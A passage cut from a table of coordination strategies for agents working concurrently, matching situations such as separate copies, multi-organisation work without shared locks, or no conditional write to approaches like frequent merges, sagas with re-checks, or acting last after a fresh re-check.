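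| Agents can work on separate copies | Minutes or hours | High for the whole job, low for each part | Yes | Private copies, with frequent merges and tests of the combined version |
| Several organisations, with no shared lock or holds | Any | High | Yes, at a cost | Saga, with a re-check before each step |
| No lock, hold or conditional write | Any | Any | No | Act last, after a fresh re-check, or block the action if a late change would be too harmful |
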